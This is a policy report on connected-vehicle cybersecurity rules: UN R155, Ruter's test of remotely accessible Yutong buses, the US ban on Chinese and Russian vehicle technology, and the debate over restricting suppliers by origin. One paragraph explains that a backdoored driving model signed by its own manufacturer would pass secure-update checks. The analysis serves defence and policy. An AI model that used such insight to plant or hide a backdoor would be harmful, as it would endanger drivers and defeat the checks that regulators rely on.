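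The EU dates for R155 come from a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis, and the British date comes from VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* lists the vehicles to which Britain applies the regulation.

Some older designs can also stay on sale in the EU under an easier test. If a manufacturer first got approval for a car before July 2024 and could not have developed it under a certified management system, it only has to show that it "adequately considered" cybersecurity during development. R155 also leaves replacement parts and components to other laws, so a car's approval is little evidence that an alarm added later by a dealer is secure.

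### Sensors and training data in the list of threats

A manufacturer must consider every threat in Annex 5 of R155, along with any other relevant risk. The annex begins with back-end servers, which ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out. It lists unauthorized internet access to a server, so manufacturers have to consider attacks like the 2026 one on two brands' login servers. But the approval tests use a vehicle, so an authority could approve a car without anyone having tried to break into the servers that unlock it.

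The annex covers some kinds of false sensor data better than others. It lists forged messages from other vehicles, false satellite-positioning signals, and an attacker who pretends to be many vehicles at once. In 2023, the UN's vehicle forum adopted clearer examples of such spoofing. The annex's main protection is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. This works for digitally signed messages but not against a mirror in front of a LiDAR or a sticker on a sign.

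The entry closest to those attacks is "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". The annex lists security controls on systems with remote access as the protection, but these would not stop an attack that uses a mirror. It also suggests comparing data from different sources, but under entries about tampering with records such as mileage. If a listed protection is not sufficient, the manufacturer must find another. In practice, the manufacturer's own risk assessment largely determines whether anyone tests a car against mirrors.

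The list of threats has no entry for poisoned training data. A backdoored driving model would fit two broader entries, one for software manipulated before an otherwise sound update and one for software "engineered to enable an attack". The listed protections are good development practice and secure update procedures, but secure update procedures would not stop a poisoned model that the manufacturer had signed itself. The duty to consider other relevant risks still applies, but an authority has firmer grounds to refuse approval over a listed threat than over one it has to raise itself.

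The attackers in the annex include dishonest staff and owners who falsify their mileage, and the entry on engineered software could cover a dishonest supplier. R155 also defines risk as possible harm "to the organization or to an individual", so a manufacturer's own losses can count, which they cannot under ISO/SAE 21434.

The list does not include the manufacturer, which writes the risk assessment and holds the keys that sign updates. R155 does not specifically require the manufacturer to assess what it could do to its customers' vehicles.

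### The Norwegian bus test

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, examined what a manufacturer could do. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes testing a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain to keep out external signals.

Ruter found that Yutong had direct digital access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. The company could reach the system that controls the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures. Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, which the platform's provider has since fixed.

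Ruter inferred from the access it found that a bus could be stopped remotely, but its account does not describe anyone doing so. Newsday makes the stronger claim that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". ScandAsia reports that Ruter found no evidence of misuse. EVMagz counts about 850 Yutong buses operating in Norway, so misuse could disrupt several cities at once.

Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. It also said it stores data from EU vehicles in Frankfurt.

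These statements only partly answer Ruter. Cutting a bus's power remotely is much easier than steering it, so it could be possible even if remote steering is not. The approval requirement would protect operators only if the bus itself enforces it, since a company that wanted to misuse its access could ignore its own policy. Where Yutong stores data doesn't affect which commands a bus accepts. The two sides contradict each other on whether the remote connection reaches the control systems, and an independent examination of the update software could settle that.

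The Dutch VDL bus had no over-the-air updates, so its maker lacked this kind of access. The comparison therefore doesn't show that European buses are safer. A new European bus with remote updates would have been a better comparison.

Yutong Bus says that its management system has EU certification and that dozens of its models have R155 approval. This did not settle Ruter's concern, because R155 approval covers how well the manufacturer keeps attackers out, while Yutong's own access was a normal function of the bus. Yutong did not need to bypass authentication or authorization to use it, and a correctly signed update from Yutong would pass every check on its origin.

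Ruter kept the buses and put controls on their connection to the outside world. Each bus has only one link between the outside world and its critical functions, so the bus is easy to disconnect. Ruter is also introducing a delay on incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. The delay would also hold back urgent security repairs, and staff might not recognize a harmful update. Ruter expects the method to become harder to apply as buses gain driver assistance and their systems become more closely connected.

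### The US rule on Chinese and Russian technology

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to exclude the technology in its January rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The rule covers the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world, such as the telematics unit, and the software that drives a car without a human. Ordinary driver assistance appears to fall outside the second category.

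DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) sets out the timetable. The software restrictions apply to software that Chinese or Russian entities designed, developed, made or supplied on or after 17 March 2026. The hardware restrictions begin with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. If a car's connectivity or automated-driving software has a foreign link in its supply chain, the manufacturer must certify its origin at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. A manufacturer that wants an exception must apply for a "specific authorization" and propose safeguards.

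The rule does not apply to cars already on the road or to vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, so it would not cover a bus like the one Ruter tested. When BIS announced the rule, it said it would regulate trucks and buses separately because their supply chains are complex. Software from before March 2026 is also exempt, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control changes it later. This exemption could discourage security repairs, since the company that knows the code best is no longer allowed to change it.

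A manufacturer with sufficient ties to China or Russia can't avoid the rule by assembling its cars in America, according to WardsAuto. In June 2026, BIS refused an authorization to Polestar, a Swedish electric-car brand backed by the Chinese group Geely, even though Polestar builds one model in South Carolina (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). Polestar confirmed the refusal in a September filing, and DIGITIMES's *BIS blocks Polestar authorization, forcing new vehicles out of US market* (2026) reports that the refusal will keep new Polestars out of the country from 2027.

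*U.S. Bans Polestar From Selling Cars* (King, 2026) reports that Volvo, which Geely also owns, received approval. The two brands share vehicles, software and production lines, according to *'Contrary To Law' Polestar Still Doesn't Understand Why It's Banned* (Kalmowitz, 2026). If the software is the same, the decisions must have depended on something else, such as the companies' ownership or the safeguards they offered. American companies need permission too. Ford has applied to keep importing its Chinese-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (AsiaOne, 2026).

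### New restrictions in 2026

Congress may soon put the restrictions into law and widen them. On 3 December 2026, the Select Committee on the CCP announced a deal between members of both chambers on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, in *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The draft covers the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to Vimal's *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (2026). Its bans would begin to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither chamber had passed the bill at the time of the announcement, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026).

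A Senate committee had advanced an earlier version in July. According to *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026), that version could ban a manufacturer's cars if Chinese entities together owned more than 15% of the company. Some senators feared that this would also apply to European carmakers, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said the bill needed substantial changes. A shareholder with 15% may have no access to the company's signing keys or servers, so the threshold is a crude measure of who could send a car a harmful update.

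In January 2026, the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including connected vehicles. Great Britain made R155 compulsory for new vehicle types in June, but R155 doesn't restrict suppliers by country.

### The case for and against restricting by origin

Supporters argue that an inspection cannot show what a manufacturer will do later, because the manufacturer can send a car different software after it passes. Chinese law also requires companies to support state intelligence work, so a company's good intentions may not be enough. A government that waited for proof of sabotage might not get it until thousands of cars stopped at once, with no quick way to replace them.

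This argument depends on access that already exists. *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that China plans to require remote management in new cars with driver assistance, so that access will probably grow. The requirement doesn't show that exported cars will have the same function or that anyone intends to misuse it.

Opponents can point out that nobody has shown that a Chinese manufacturer sabotaged a vehicle through its remote access, and that the ability to do harm isn't evidence of a plan. A company that disabled its customers' buses would probably destroy its export business. That risk is a strong deterrent in peacetime but a much weaker one in a war, when a government might accept the loss.

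The American bill also has an openly commercial purpose. Representative John Moolenaar, one of its sponsors, said that it would "level the playing field" for American workers before he discussed the data the cars collect. Senator Elissa Slotkin called it "an issue of both economic and national security". A trade motive doesn't make the security risk false, but it is a reason to check whether the measures fit the risk, and they fit it only partly. The existing rule exempts buses and the cars already on the road, which an attacker could misuse now, while the July version of the bill would have punished minority shareholdings.

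Manufacturers elsewhere have the same remote access. The faulty Jeep update showed that an American brand's software can also cut a car's power on the road. But American courts and regulators can act against a company in Detroit more easily than one in Zhengzhou. Norway has no such authority over either company. A country that builds few cars would have to distrust nearly every supplier, rely on its allies, or limit what any manufacturer can do alone.

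The last option would treat all brands alike. For example, a vehicle could reject an update until both the manufacturer and an independent body had signed it, and it could keep running even if the manufacturer's servers sent a command to disable it. Fleet operators like Ruter can build some of this themselves, but private owners can't. The independent body would need the skill to find hidden functions in millions of lines of code, and attackers would target its signing keys. Its review would also delay urgent repairs.

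### Have the rules reduced attacks?

There appears to be no direct evidence that either kind of rule has reduced attacks. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, writes that someone still needs to check whether organizations apply the standards and UN regulations in production. The counts of software flaws by Basu, Staron and their colleagues can't show whether the rules have reduced attacks, because they end in September 2024, two months after R155 began to apply to all new cars in the EU. They also measure reported flaws, which may increase when a law makes manufacturers look harder for them.

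The best information may be in the annual reports that manufacturers send to the approval authorities under R155, which describe new attacks and the state of existing protections. The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish these reports. If authorities released even just how long manufacturers took to fix each reported flaw, researchers could compare repair times for cars approved under R155 with those for older models from the same manufacturer.

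The American restrictions are even harder to judge by results. No manufacturer is known to have sabotaged its own connected cars, so if none does so under the ban, the ban may have prevented an attack, but it is equally possible that none would have happened anyway.
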